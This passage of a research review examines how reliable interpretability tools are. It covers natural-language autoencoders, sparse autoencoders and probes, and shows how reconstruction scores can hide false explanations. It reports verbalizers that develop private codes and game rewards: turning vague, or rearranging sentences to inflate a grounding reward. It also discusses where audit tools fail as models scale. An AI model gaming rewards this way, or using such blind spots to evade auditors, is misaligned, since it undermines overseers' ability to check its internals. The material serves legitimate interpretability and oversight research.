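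Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist of a text and very little on its specifics. A small experiment on Qwen3.6-27B suggests that the specific words still help the reconstructor. When a researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in explanations with others of the same type, the FVE fell by 0.22. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the names lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of the specific claims were already false before the replacement, but a false name can still help if it suggests the right subject. For example, naming the wrong software company still indicates that the text is about software. If only one such name is changed, the others still convey the gist, which would explain why single edits have so little effect.

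Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the deletion test on the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Haiku 4.5 judging whether each claim was true. The result was more favourable, since deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Even so, the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

The two results are compatible. Deleting a claim removes everything it contributed, including hints about the topic, while a careful edit changes a detail and preserves the topic. The kind of claim may also explain part of the difference. Claims about a text's theme are more often true than claims about its details, and if a reconstructor relies on gist, deleting a thematic claim would reduce reconstruction quality more, whether or not the claim was true. Separating the effect of truth from that of theme would require comparing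 true and false claims that are equally specific.

### Picking the true account out of a lineup

Denamganaï made this kind of comparison with whole explanations, using 40 real chatbot conversations and an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer explained one activation near the end of each conversation, and he treated this explanation as the true account. To compare it with other accounts, he used the reconstructor to turn each one into a vector. The account whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the activation won.

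The most important competing explanations were fluent rewrites of the original that changed one, two or four claims. A separate language model wrote them, keeping 96 to 98% of the original words. One rewrite changed the topic of the user's question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. Many rewrites just replaced a word with a near-synonym, so Denamganaï kept only those that a judge model confirmed had changed the meaning. As a control, he also swapped words mechanically, which changed the wording without necessarily making a claim false.

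| Competing account | Share of comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 1.00 (320 of 320) |
| Mechanical swap of one word, six methods | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Fluent rival with one changed claim | 0.60 |
| Fluent rivals, across all three numbers of changes | 0.56 to 0.64 |

The explanations identified their own activations almost perfectly but were much less useful for deciding which of two similar accounts was true. For rivals with one changed claim, the 95% interval ran from 0.47 to 0.73, which is compatible with chance, though there may be a weak signal of truth. Fluent rivals were slightly easier to reject than mechanical swaps made by any of the six methods. Denamganaï had predicted they would be harder.

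The signal is so weak because making one claim in an explanation false barely changes the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the reconstructed and true activations. This error is already about 22 degrees for an unedited explanation. Changing one claim adds an average of 0.06 degrees, whereas using another conversation's explanation adds almost 24. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average, far more than making one claim false.

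Some features of the test favour the NLA. The judge in the lineup is the reconstructor, which was trained with the verbalizer, and its score uses the real activation. A human monitor has neither advantage. But the test could also make the NLA look worse than it is, because it treats the verbalizer's explanation as true, although NLAs make many false claims. If the original explanation contained "trademark" and the rival contained "copyright", and both were wrong, even an ideal judge would have no reason to choose the original. Such pairs would pull the result towards 0.5. Checking the original claims against the conversations would show how many pairs contained one true and one false statement.

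The rival accounts also concerned only the content of the conversation. Someone who read the conversation could presumably have picked the true account easily, though Denamganaï didn't test this. It is still unknown whether an NLA does better or worse on claims about a model's intentions.

### Looking for private codes

A false sentence could also carry precise information if the verbalizer and the reconstructor both used it as a code for something other than its ordinary meaning. Paraphrase tests can reveal some of these codes.

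Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the explanations from their NLAs for Claude models. Paraphrasing an explanation, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Condensing it to two or three sentences and rewriting it to make it coherent each lowered FVE substantially. The researchers point out that both changes remove information, so these drops are poor evidence of a code. Still, the coherence rewrite removed claims that contradicted each other. Such claims can't all be true, so some of the text that helped the reconstructor may have been false.

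On the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto found the following scores:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Denamganaï did not find the code he had expected the pair to use, one that depended on the exact choice of words. A paraphrase should have destroyed such a code, but in his test on 60 conversations, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 2% of the distance to another conversation's account. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%. About one paraphrase in twenty, however, moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and nothing in the text showed which paraphrases these were.

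Paraphrasing would miss a word that consistently has the wrong meaning. To catch one, a researcher has to know what every activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small, eight-layer language models on artificial stories. Each story followed a template with five blanks: a person's name, a place, an object, an activity and a thing found at the end. Each blank had 8 to 20 possible words. Dingeto read the activation after the first three blanks but before the last two, so it couldn't contain the activity or the thing found.

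In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation described her being at a market with a mirror and going on to paint, yet it scored 0.94. Replacing one of the false words "market", "mirror" or "paint" with another false word lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while replacing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was using the false words as signals and barely using the correct name. Dingeto calls such wording a private code.

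Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of story. For the affected blanks, the share of grounded words was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true words. This happened even though the warm start used correct descriptions.

To confirm that the meanings were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. The overall reconstruction score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

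This is good evidence that standard training can produce private codes, but the artificial stories make them unusually easy to form. The template requires the verbalizer to name an activity even when the activation contains no information about one. That word can then encode something else, and the small vocabulary makes its new meaning easy to learn. In ordinary prose, the verbalizer can leave out details that are missing from the activation, and it starts with much stronger associations between words and their usual meanings. Swapping in an independent reconstructor would be a useful test for a full-sized NLA, since it can reveal a word that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor both misuse, even when the misuse survives every paraphrase.

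### Training for longer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims in their NLAs' explanations stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose during training, which suggests that incomplete training is not the only cause of false claims. The quality of the writing declined. The NLAs did improve on five tasks, including ones that required the explanation to reveal something about the text or the user, but some of the gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86%.

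That flat rate conflicts with the fall in claim accuracy from 21% to 7.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments differ in the target model, the amount of training data, the length limit on explanations and the grading method, so it isn't clear which result is typical, but neither shows that reconstruction training reduces false claims. A tighter length limit could plausibly make training more harmful to accuracy, since the verbalizer would have to compress its text into fragments that a judge marks as wrong or meaningless.

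In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on Qwen3-8B, every evaluation improved at first, but two later declined while the reconstruction reward rose. This pattern, averaged over 12 runs with four versions of the recipe, is the best-replicated evidence on longer training.

The two evaluations with declining scores both tested for information that an auditor might want. In one, Qwen answered problems from a mathematics benchmark without showing its work. The NLA explained the activation just before the answer, and a judge decided whether any of five explanations named a plausible method. In the other, the NLA explained activations from prose written between 1700 and 1920, and a judge used the explanations to place each excerpt in one of three periods. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information contributes little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with details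 that contribute more. The variance argument predicts this for weak content, although they didn't measure how much of the variance this information accounts for.

Scores on other evaluations kept improving for most of training. One evaluation used versions of Qwen that had learned to keep a word secret, and the explanations revealed the word increasingly often. Another tested whether the NLA would mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. By contrast, after iteration 100 the explanations got no better at revealing a blog author's age. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about age, because even Claude Opus 4.8 has trouble inferring it from the text.

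Longer training can therefore improve one kind of content in the explanations while making another worse, and the FVE doesn't show which kind improved. If the team had stopped at iteration 100 or tested only for secret words, it would have missed the decline.

### Rewarding truth directly

The obvious remedy is to add truth to the reward. After 500 ordinary iterations, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more with a second term:

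reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

Here s is the explanation's accuracy score, from 1 to 9, which Claude Opus assigned after reading the source text and four continuations generated by a language model. A score of 5 added nothing to the reward, and the constant β was set so that the new term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Claim accuracy rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention artificially added concepts.

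Using a factuality reward from the beginning worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One text described a prize-giving for students of Korean, with gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with factuality training throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. This is more accurate but doesn't tell the reader much. With only 50 iterations of factuality training, vagueness rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

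A simpler reward had a similar effect in the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. The researcher rewarded the verbalizer for the share of its names, numbers and quotations that appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. The false warm start had also changed accuracy much more than reconstruction. The higher share doesn't prove that the verbalizer had become better at reading activations, because exact matching also rewards copying.

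Both rewards depend on claims that someone can check against a text. Bazzani and Mossing's scheme neither rewarded nor penalized statements about the target model's inner state. An NLA could therefore become reliable about Korean language events while its statements about the model's intentions stayed as unreliable as before, and readers might then trust those statements more.

Dingeto tried rewarding grounding instead. The training reward went up, but the share of specific claims that passed the independent test stayed at about 2%. The verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Picking the most truthful of five explanations reduced the rate of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

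Dingeto's preferred solution is to train the target model so that its activations are easier to read. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to one of the target's layers. During training, they try to recover content that the developer has chosen in advance, and the target model minimises

language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss of the added predictors.

The weight w sets how strongly the second goal influences the model. The correct answers come from the training text, so the predictors can't succeed by sharing a private code with a verbalizer. Dingeto then discards the predictors and tests the activations with new probes.

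This worked well on the artificial stories. New NLAs stated the name, place and object correctly nearly every time, the reconstruction depended on those words, and no private codes appeared in five runs. The target model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a natural-log unit). The NLAs still invented the activity and the ending, which the activations couldn't contain, but the reconstruction didn't depend on those details.

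The gains were smaller on Pythia-160M, a real language model with 160 million parameters. When the chosen content was 64 words, 44 to 46% of the words that a new verbalizer reported had occurred in the text, up from about 6%. False but grounded wording became less common but did not disappear. Probes recovered the same content much more accurately than the verbalizer reported it, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer failed to report accurately. Covering 512 words instead of 64 increased the penalty from about 0.01 nats to between 0.14 and 0.20.

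RECAP requires a developer to know in advance which content matters and to train the target model for it. After this training stopped, 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the benefit. The method also makes information readable without showing that the model uses it. Dingeto found that the reconstruction score offers little protection against someone who deliberately edits explanations to deceive. Even so, RECAP supports the diagnosis that some false explanations come from what the target model stores, and that training only the NLA cannot fix them.

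### What one model of one size can show

An experiment on one model can prove that a high score doesn't guarantee true explanations, but it can't show whether the problem grows with model size. If 2% of specific claims are grounded when the target model has 7 billion parameters, the figure for a model ten times as large could be 1% or 20%. It could rise if the larger model's activations contain more of the specific facts that Dingeto's probes couldn't find, which would give the reconstructor something to check claims against. It could fall if they contain more weak content that an explanation can omit with almost no loss in score.

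Combining these experiments into a comparison across model sizes would be a mistake. Private codes appeared in every standard run on tiny models trained on template stories, while the paraphrase tests on Qwen2.5-7B found little sign of hidden codes. Codes could disappear as models grow, but the difference could equally be due to the artificial stories or to the paraphrase tests, which can't detect the kind of code that Dingeto found.

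The experiments are also not fully independent. The false warm start, the test of individual claims and the lineup all used Qwen2.5-7B, and Claude models made many of the judgements about truth. A peculiarity of Qwen2.5-7B or a consistent error by the Claude judges could affect several results at once. Bazzani and Mossing's work on Qwen3-8B helps, but it also relies on Claude as a judge, and its target is almost the same size.

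The false warm start experiment is the most useful one for comparing model sizes. Its two NLAs had the same target and almost the same FVE, but the warm start alone made an elevenfold difference in claim accuracy. So if explanations are less accurate for a large model than for a small one, the training recipe could be the cause, even if the two tools have the same FVE.

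## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

Few studies have measured both reconstruction quality and the reliability of explanations on target models of different sizes. Most of these comparisons are uncontrolled, and their results disagree.

### NLAs for three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is its line of small models and Opus its line of large ones. All three NLAs read activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the target model, and the researchers used the same training texts for each.

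The NLA for Opus, the largest model, had the lowest reconstruction score (FVE) throughout training, while the two Haiku models had similar FVE curves. Yet the Opus NLA scored best on four of the five evaluations of whether explanations reveal information that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. This is the reverse of the feared pattern, in which a larger model has better reconstruction but less informative explanations.

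The researchers note that the comparison is not controlled. They chose the training budget and settings separately for each model, so the NLAs differ in training steps and in computation per step. The target models also come from different generations, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of changes in Anthropic's training data and methods. The lower FVE for Opus could be due to less training relative to its size.

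However, differences in FVE probably don't explain Opus's lead. Evaluation scores generally rose with FVE during training, so comparing the three NLAs at equal FVE would more likely widen the lead than remove it.

A verbalizer that is better at guessing could produce the same lead. Suppose one activation from Haiku and one from Opus both encode that the user works night shifts on a hospital ward. Haiku's verbalizer might report the hospital and the shifts, while Opus's might infer that the user is a nurse. The evaluation would favour Opus even though its activation contained no more information. The Opus explanation is better for someone who wants to know the user's occupation, but it may be worse for an auditor who wants to know whether the target model had represented the user as a nurse, because it presents the verbalizer's inference as the target's state.

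The evaluations can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the verbalizer grows along with the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. They designed the tasks to compare NLAs with each other, especially over a single training run, not to show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the transcript would miss.

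A larger model may have a lower FVE because its activations probably contain more distinct content, while explanations have fewer than 500 tokens regardless of the target model's size. If so, the drop in FVE would be a useful warning that the explanations omit more. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on the Claude models.

### How often claims about the text are true

The group that trained an NLA on false descriptions also reports claim accuracy for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, which had an FVE of 0.61. Its claims about a text's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for claims about details. The group's own ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a higher FVE, 0.70, but only 7.6% of its claims were true. Choosing between these two tools by FVE would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

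It would be tempting to conclude that explanations become several times more accurate as models grow. But the two measurements differ in nearly everything else:

| | Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Maximum length of an explanation | Just under 500 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Reported accuracy | Separate figures for themes, entities and details | One figure for all claims |
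| Training | Anthropic's own data and budget | A small run on 20,000 documents |

Pooling the claims also causes a problem because overall accuracy depends on what kinds of claims an NLA makes. With the Opus figures, if half the claims were about themes, a quarter about entities and a quarter about details, overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 64 + 0.25 × 28 + 0.25 × 24 = 45%. If a fifth were about themes and the rest were split equally between entities and details, it would be about 34%, even though the NLA was just as accurate on each kind of claim.

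A more fluent verbalizer might well add more details, which would lower overall accuracy even if its claims about themes stayed just as accurate. An NLA for a larger model could also seem more reliable because it wrote more about themes. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need to report accuracy separately for each kind of claim.

### Editing the explanation of a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a version of the rhyme experiment on both a small and a large Claude model, so the two models can be compared by their behaviour.

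For Opus 4.6, the edit changed the rabbit references in the explanation to mouse references, and the rhyme word "habit" to "house". With Δ as the difference between the two reconstructed vectors, the researchers steered the model by replacing its activation h with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push relative to the length of h. Once α reached 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at roughly equal rates, but even at the best setting they made up fewer than 80% of completions. The researchers put the overall success rate at about half.

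Direct patching, a stricter test, replaces the activation outright with the edited reconstruction. It failed on Opus 4.6 but consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse".

The steering test is easier to pass than the patching test because steering adds a vector to the original activation and keeps everything the NLA failed to reconstruct, while patching removes it. With an FVE of around 0.6, patching removes roughly 40% of the variance, and the model may need some of that to carry out any plan at all. An explanation could therefore correctly identify the planned rhyme and still fail the patching test.

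The researchers also used NLAs at different layers in the two models. The Haiku 3.5 NLA was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. The Opus NLA read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and nobody had established that the plan was most influential there. The researchers suggest that the relevant layer may be elsewhere, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. Repeating the test on Opus at several layers would help distinguish the first possibility from the other two.

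The evidence that patching gets harder with size comes from one couplet tested on two models, with two different choices of layer. The steering result is also hard to interpret because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, whether or not it had a plan. The researchers avoided this problem in a second edit on Opus, which changed an explanation to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded. The model then answered with odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. They report no such test on a smaller model.

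### Labels and reconstruction in older work

In 2023, before NLAs existed, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which examined how model size affects labels. They had GPT-4 write a short label for a neuron, a single unit of a network, and then predict the neuron's activity from the label alone. They scored each label by how well the predictions matched the real activity. Labels scored worse for larger target models, possibly because the later layers of those models are harder to explain. Reliability appears to decline with size here, but the study had no reconstruction score that could have hidden the decline.

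Gao and colleagues found that an SAE of fixed size reconstructs the activations of larger models in the GPT-4 family less well, so in this case the problem did show up in the reconstruction score. They also replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation, so the SAE had lost a lot of what the model uses. This test measures the effect of that loss on the model's behaviour, but not whether the labels on the 16 million entries were correct or whether they were worse than the labels for a smaller model.

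### A few very large activations can inflate the score

The FVE of an SAE can stay high because the SAE reconstructs a few very large activations that have little to do with the content of the text. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous activations in a few dimensions. These *massive activations* help later layers control where attention goes, and they vary so much more than everything else that most of the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

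Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction, U₁ the fraction left unexplained along it, and U₂ the fraction left unexplained in all other directions, which the paper calls content variance. The total unexplained fraction is then

1 − FVE = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and the total unexplained fraction is about (1 − w)U₂. In Qwen2.5-7B, w is 0.9989 and U₂ is 0.33, so the unexplained fraction is 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, and the FVE is 0.9996. A developer would think the SAE was nearly perfect even though it misses a third of the content variance.

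The same paper reports results for SAEs trained on four models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research on how language models develop. Every SAE had 64 active directions and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation, and was trained on the same amount of data. The paper makes no claim about model size, so the comparison below is this report's interpretation of the published figures.

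| Pythia model | FVE | Content variance unexplained | Increase in the model's loss | Label score, random features | Label score, most important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.980 | 11% | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| 160M | 0.990 | 15% | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1.4B | 0.991 | 23% | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 6.9B | 0.987 | 28% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The FVE hardly changed from the smallest model to the largest, but the share of content variance left unexplained more than doubled. This is the clearest case of a decline across sizes that didn't show in the headline score. But the decline was in another kind of reconstruction, and worse reconstruction of content doesn't necessarily mean worse explanations.

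Some of that decline is expected, because the recipe keeps the number of active directions at 64 while the activations grow from 512 numbers in the smallest model to 4,096 in the largest. A much simpler method, which always uses the 64 directions with the most variance after the dominant one, left 34% of the content variance unexplained in the smallest model and 74% in the largest. This method's solution can be calculated exactly, so its greater error in the largest model can't be due to insufficient training of a large dictionary. The content of the larger model's activations is spread over more directions, so 64 of them capture less of it.

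The increase in loss measures how much worse the target model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. By this measure, the SAE for the 1.4-billion-parameter model was the best of the four and the SAE for the largest model was the worst, so there is no steady trend with model size.

The label scores are closest to what a user means by reliability. One language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature (a direction in the SAE's dictionary), and another used the label to judge whether the feature would be active in a new text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For randomly chosen features, the labels became more predictive as the target model grew. The trend was the same when the two language models swapped roles, with scores rising from 0.70 to 0.73 to 0.79. The same two models labelled and judged the features at every size, so the improvement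 can't come from a more capable labeller, as it could with an NLA.

Labels were poor at every size for the 100 most important features, meaning those whose removal from the reconstruction most damaged the target model's predictions. Many of these features were fragments of the dominant direction, which an SAE can split up in many equally good ways. In the most affected models, about 45 of the top 50 had no match when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. A label for such a feature describes the result of one SAE training run more than a stable part of the target model.

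Each label score averages 100 features from a single SAE, so small differences mean little. Scores for random features were almost the same in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The Pythia figures therefore suggest that labels needn't get worse as models get larger, but don't establish that they get better.

### Failures that follow the dominant direction

The paper also used subject–verb agreement to test whether an SAE's most important features control the model's behaviour. The test copied the values of five features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the other way round. The edit succeeded if the model switched to the other verb form, and a control edit from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not change the verb.

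| Target model | Variance along the dominant direction | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 56% |

Edit failures follow the share of variance along the dominant direction much more closely than they follow the number of parameters, which suggests that model size is not the cause. Within the Pythia models, the success rate does drop from 75% to zero as size increases, while FVE stays at about 0.98 or higher. But edits also failed on GPT-2, which is smaller than Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the table, more than half of the edits worked.

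Excluding fragments of the dominant direction from the list of important features raised the success rate for Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 67%, without any change to the SAE. The rate for Pythia-6.9B stayed at 0%. This remaining failure could be related to model size, but one SAE on one task isn't enough to tell.

A developer can correct the score by reporting the content variance separately, or by rescaling every activation to the same length before measuring the error. For a published SAE on GPT-2, the content error was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations and 1.03 times the total error after rescaling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale activations to length 1 when they train and score NLAs, so a few very large vectors can't dominate the FVE in the same way.

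### A warning about undertrained tools

A research log called *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) comes closer to the feared pattern but is weak evidence. It compares SAEs on three small Pythia models, measuring both FVE and how much the target model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. With eight active directions in a middle layer, the results were:

| Pythia model | FVE | Increase in loss |
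|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.81 | 63% |
| 160M | 0.91 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.96 | 73% |

The FVE improved with model size even though the SAE preserved the model's behaviour less well. According to the log, this happened because the denominator of the FVE, the variance of the activations, grew faster than the squared error. Between the models with 70 and 410 million parameters, the squared error per token rose nearly fourfold, from 44 to 161, while the variance rose about 18-fold, from 227 to 4,131. Cosine similarity, which doesn't divide by the variance, was lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

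The increases in loss are much less certain than the FVE figures. The confidence intervals for the loss increases overlap, and the author trained only one SAE for each setting. Every SAE received the same amount of training, although those for larger models had larger dictionaries. In the SAE for the 410-million-parameter model, only 12% of the dictionary entries were active on the test texts.

When the author used 32 active directions and ten times as much training, the order reversed. The reconstruction raised the loss by 10% for the 70-million-parameter model and 8% for the 410-million-parameter one. Too little training therefore explains at least part of the apparent effect of size at 32 directions. The author didn't repeat the whole comparison at eight directions, where the gap had been largest, but five times as much training cut the increase in loss for the smallest model from 66%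 to 33%.

In comparisons across model sizes, a fixed training budget can leave the larger model's tool further from its best performance, even though it is easy to describe and looks fair. Training each tool until it stops improving would avoid this, but would give the larger model's tool more training. A convincing study would report results from both approaches.

### Label scores on models with random weights

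Better labels also need a control, because a label can predict when a feature is active without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. The two sets of SAEs received broadly similar scores for reconstruction and label quality.

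A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and words are easy to label. A feature that is active on the word "Tuesday" will get a good label whether or not the network uses that information.

The random-weight control limits what we can conclude from the rise in Pythia label scores from 0.72 to 0.81. The rise shows that a language model given the labels could more accurately predict when the average feature is active, but not that the labels describe the larger model's computation better. To show that, a study would have to include random-weight versions at every size and check whether the gap between trained and random models grows.

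### Suites of SAEs for whole model families

Such studies take less compute with published suites of SAEs, such as Gemma Scope 2 for Google's Gemma family and Qwen-Scope for Qwen models. A researcher could take SAEs from either suite, label their features with the same language model throughout, and test the labels on the same texts at every model size.

The FVE would need correcting first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* divides the fraction of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction by the fraction left unexplained in total, and reports the median ratio for each suite. The median is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, so an SAE that leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained would typically leave about 21% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-Scope the median is almost 99, mostly because its training excluded activations with extreme lengths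 and the evaluation included them. Excluding a similar set from the evaluation, about 0.8% of activations in the layers tested, reduced ratios of 92 to 220 to about 1.03.

If the strength of the dominant direction varies within a model family, as it does among the Pythia models, an uncorrected FVE would distort the comparison even if the SAE designs are identical. These medians each cover a whole suite and don't show whether explanations of larger models are less reliable.

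### Methods without a reconstruction score

In computer vision, larger models haven't consistently been easier to explain. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict the activity of single units in nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. Participants saw example images for a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 130,000 answers showed no benefit from larger models or more training data, and the newest models did slightly worse than the oldest. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) studied image attribution, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a model's answer. It compared the highlighted areas with outlines of the relevant object or diseased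 tissue for 11 models with 7 to 303 million parameters. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. However, an accurate explanation can score poorly on this test if the model relied on something outside the outline.

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions, such as whether a patient with a slightly different profile has heart disease. Their score is the share of the possible improvement in the second model's accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 9/30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among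 proprietary models.

Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. The rate fell from 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 7% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Among the proprietary models, the rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.5 (6%) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (9%), but higher for Gemini 3 Pro (8%) than for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (6%). They suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. The models wrote these explanations without access to activations, so the result can't be applied to NLAs. But it does show that reliability can improve with size among small models and then level off, which a comparison of only two models would miss.

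### The comparisons side by side

In the table, a comparison counts as partly controlled if the researchers applied the same method and test at every size but other important differences remained.

| Study | Target models | Reconstruction as size grows | Reliability as size grows | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLA evaluations | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Lowest for Opus | Opus best on four of five tests | No; training budgets and model generations differ |
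| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, patching of the rhyme | Haiku 3.5, Opus 4.6 | Not compared at matching layers | Works on Haiku, fails on Opus | No; the layers differ |
| Bills and colleagues | OpenAI language models of several sizes | No such score | Labels get worse | Partly |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 family | Worse with a fixed dictionary | Not compared | Yes, for reconstruction only |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Flat overall, worse for content | Labels of random features improve; feature edits fail above 70M | Partly; the number of active directions is fixed |
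| *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* | Pythia, 70M to 410M | Better | Behaviour preserved less well, but the order reverses in one setting with more training | Weakly; one SAE per setting |
| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B, trained and random | Similar for trained and random weights | Label scores also similar | Yes, as a test of the scores and not of size |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nine vision models, 7M to 89M | No such score | No improvement | Partly; designs differ |
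| Cedro and Chlebus | 11 vision models, 7M to 303M | No such score | No consistent trend | Partly; designs and pretraining differ |
| Mayne and colleagues | 18 language models | No such score | Better in two open families, no clear trend among proprietary models | Partly; models differ in training |

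## Tools applied to a model they were not trained on

Developers who frequently update a model may not want to build new interpretability tools each time. Reusing an old tool takes less work, but it was trained only on the old model's activations, so its explanations of the new model may be wrong. Developers might not notice, because only some tools have a score that drops when the activations change.

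### Why a tool can't simply be plugged in

The first obstacle is that activations from different models can differ in length. An activation of the smallest Pythia model discussed above has 512 numbers, and one from the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 4,096. A probe for the small model has 512 weights, so it can't be multiplied with the larger model's activation. This failure can't go unnoticed, because the program would stop with an error.

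Even when two models have activations of the same length, they can use the same direction for different things. Training starts from random weights, so two training runs may represent "positive review" in different directions. When Dingeto moved probes between small models trained from different random seeds, the probes performed at chance in all six pairs.

Researchers take three approaches when a tool was not trained on the model they want to study. They may reuse the tool on a later version of the same model and hope that the directions have barely changed. They may fit a map that translates one model's activations into another's. Or they may repeat the training procedure on the new model, as Anthropic did for its three Claude NLAs, which produces a new tool with its own errors.

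### Probes on a model that keeps changing

Suppose a probe for positive film reviews has weights w = (1, 0) and offset b = 0. A positive review produces the activation (2, 0.5) and a negative one (−2, 0.5), so the probe outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If further training of the model swaps the two coordinates, the activations become (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), and the probe outputs 0.62 for both. The second coordinate still separates the two reviews, so swapping the coordinates back would make the probe work again.

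Dingeto found that real probes can fail in much the same way. As small target models continued training, their probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. To repair them, Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new models, which gave about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map from the new activations h′ to the old ones:

h ≈ Ah′ + c.

Mapping the activations requires no labels. Feeding the mapped activations to the old probes restored their performance in all nine cases, including moves between seeds. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or skewing the space with a correction of rank 16 to 64, meaning one that acts along 16 to 64 independent directions.

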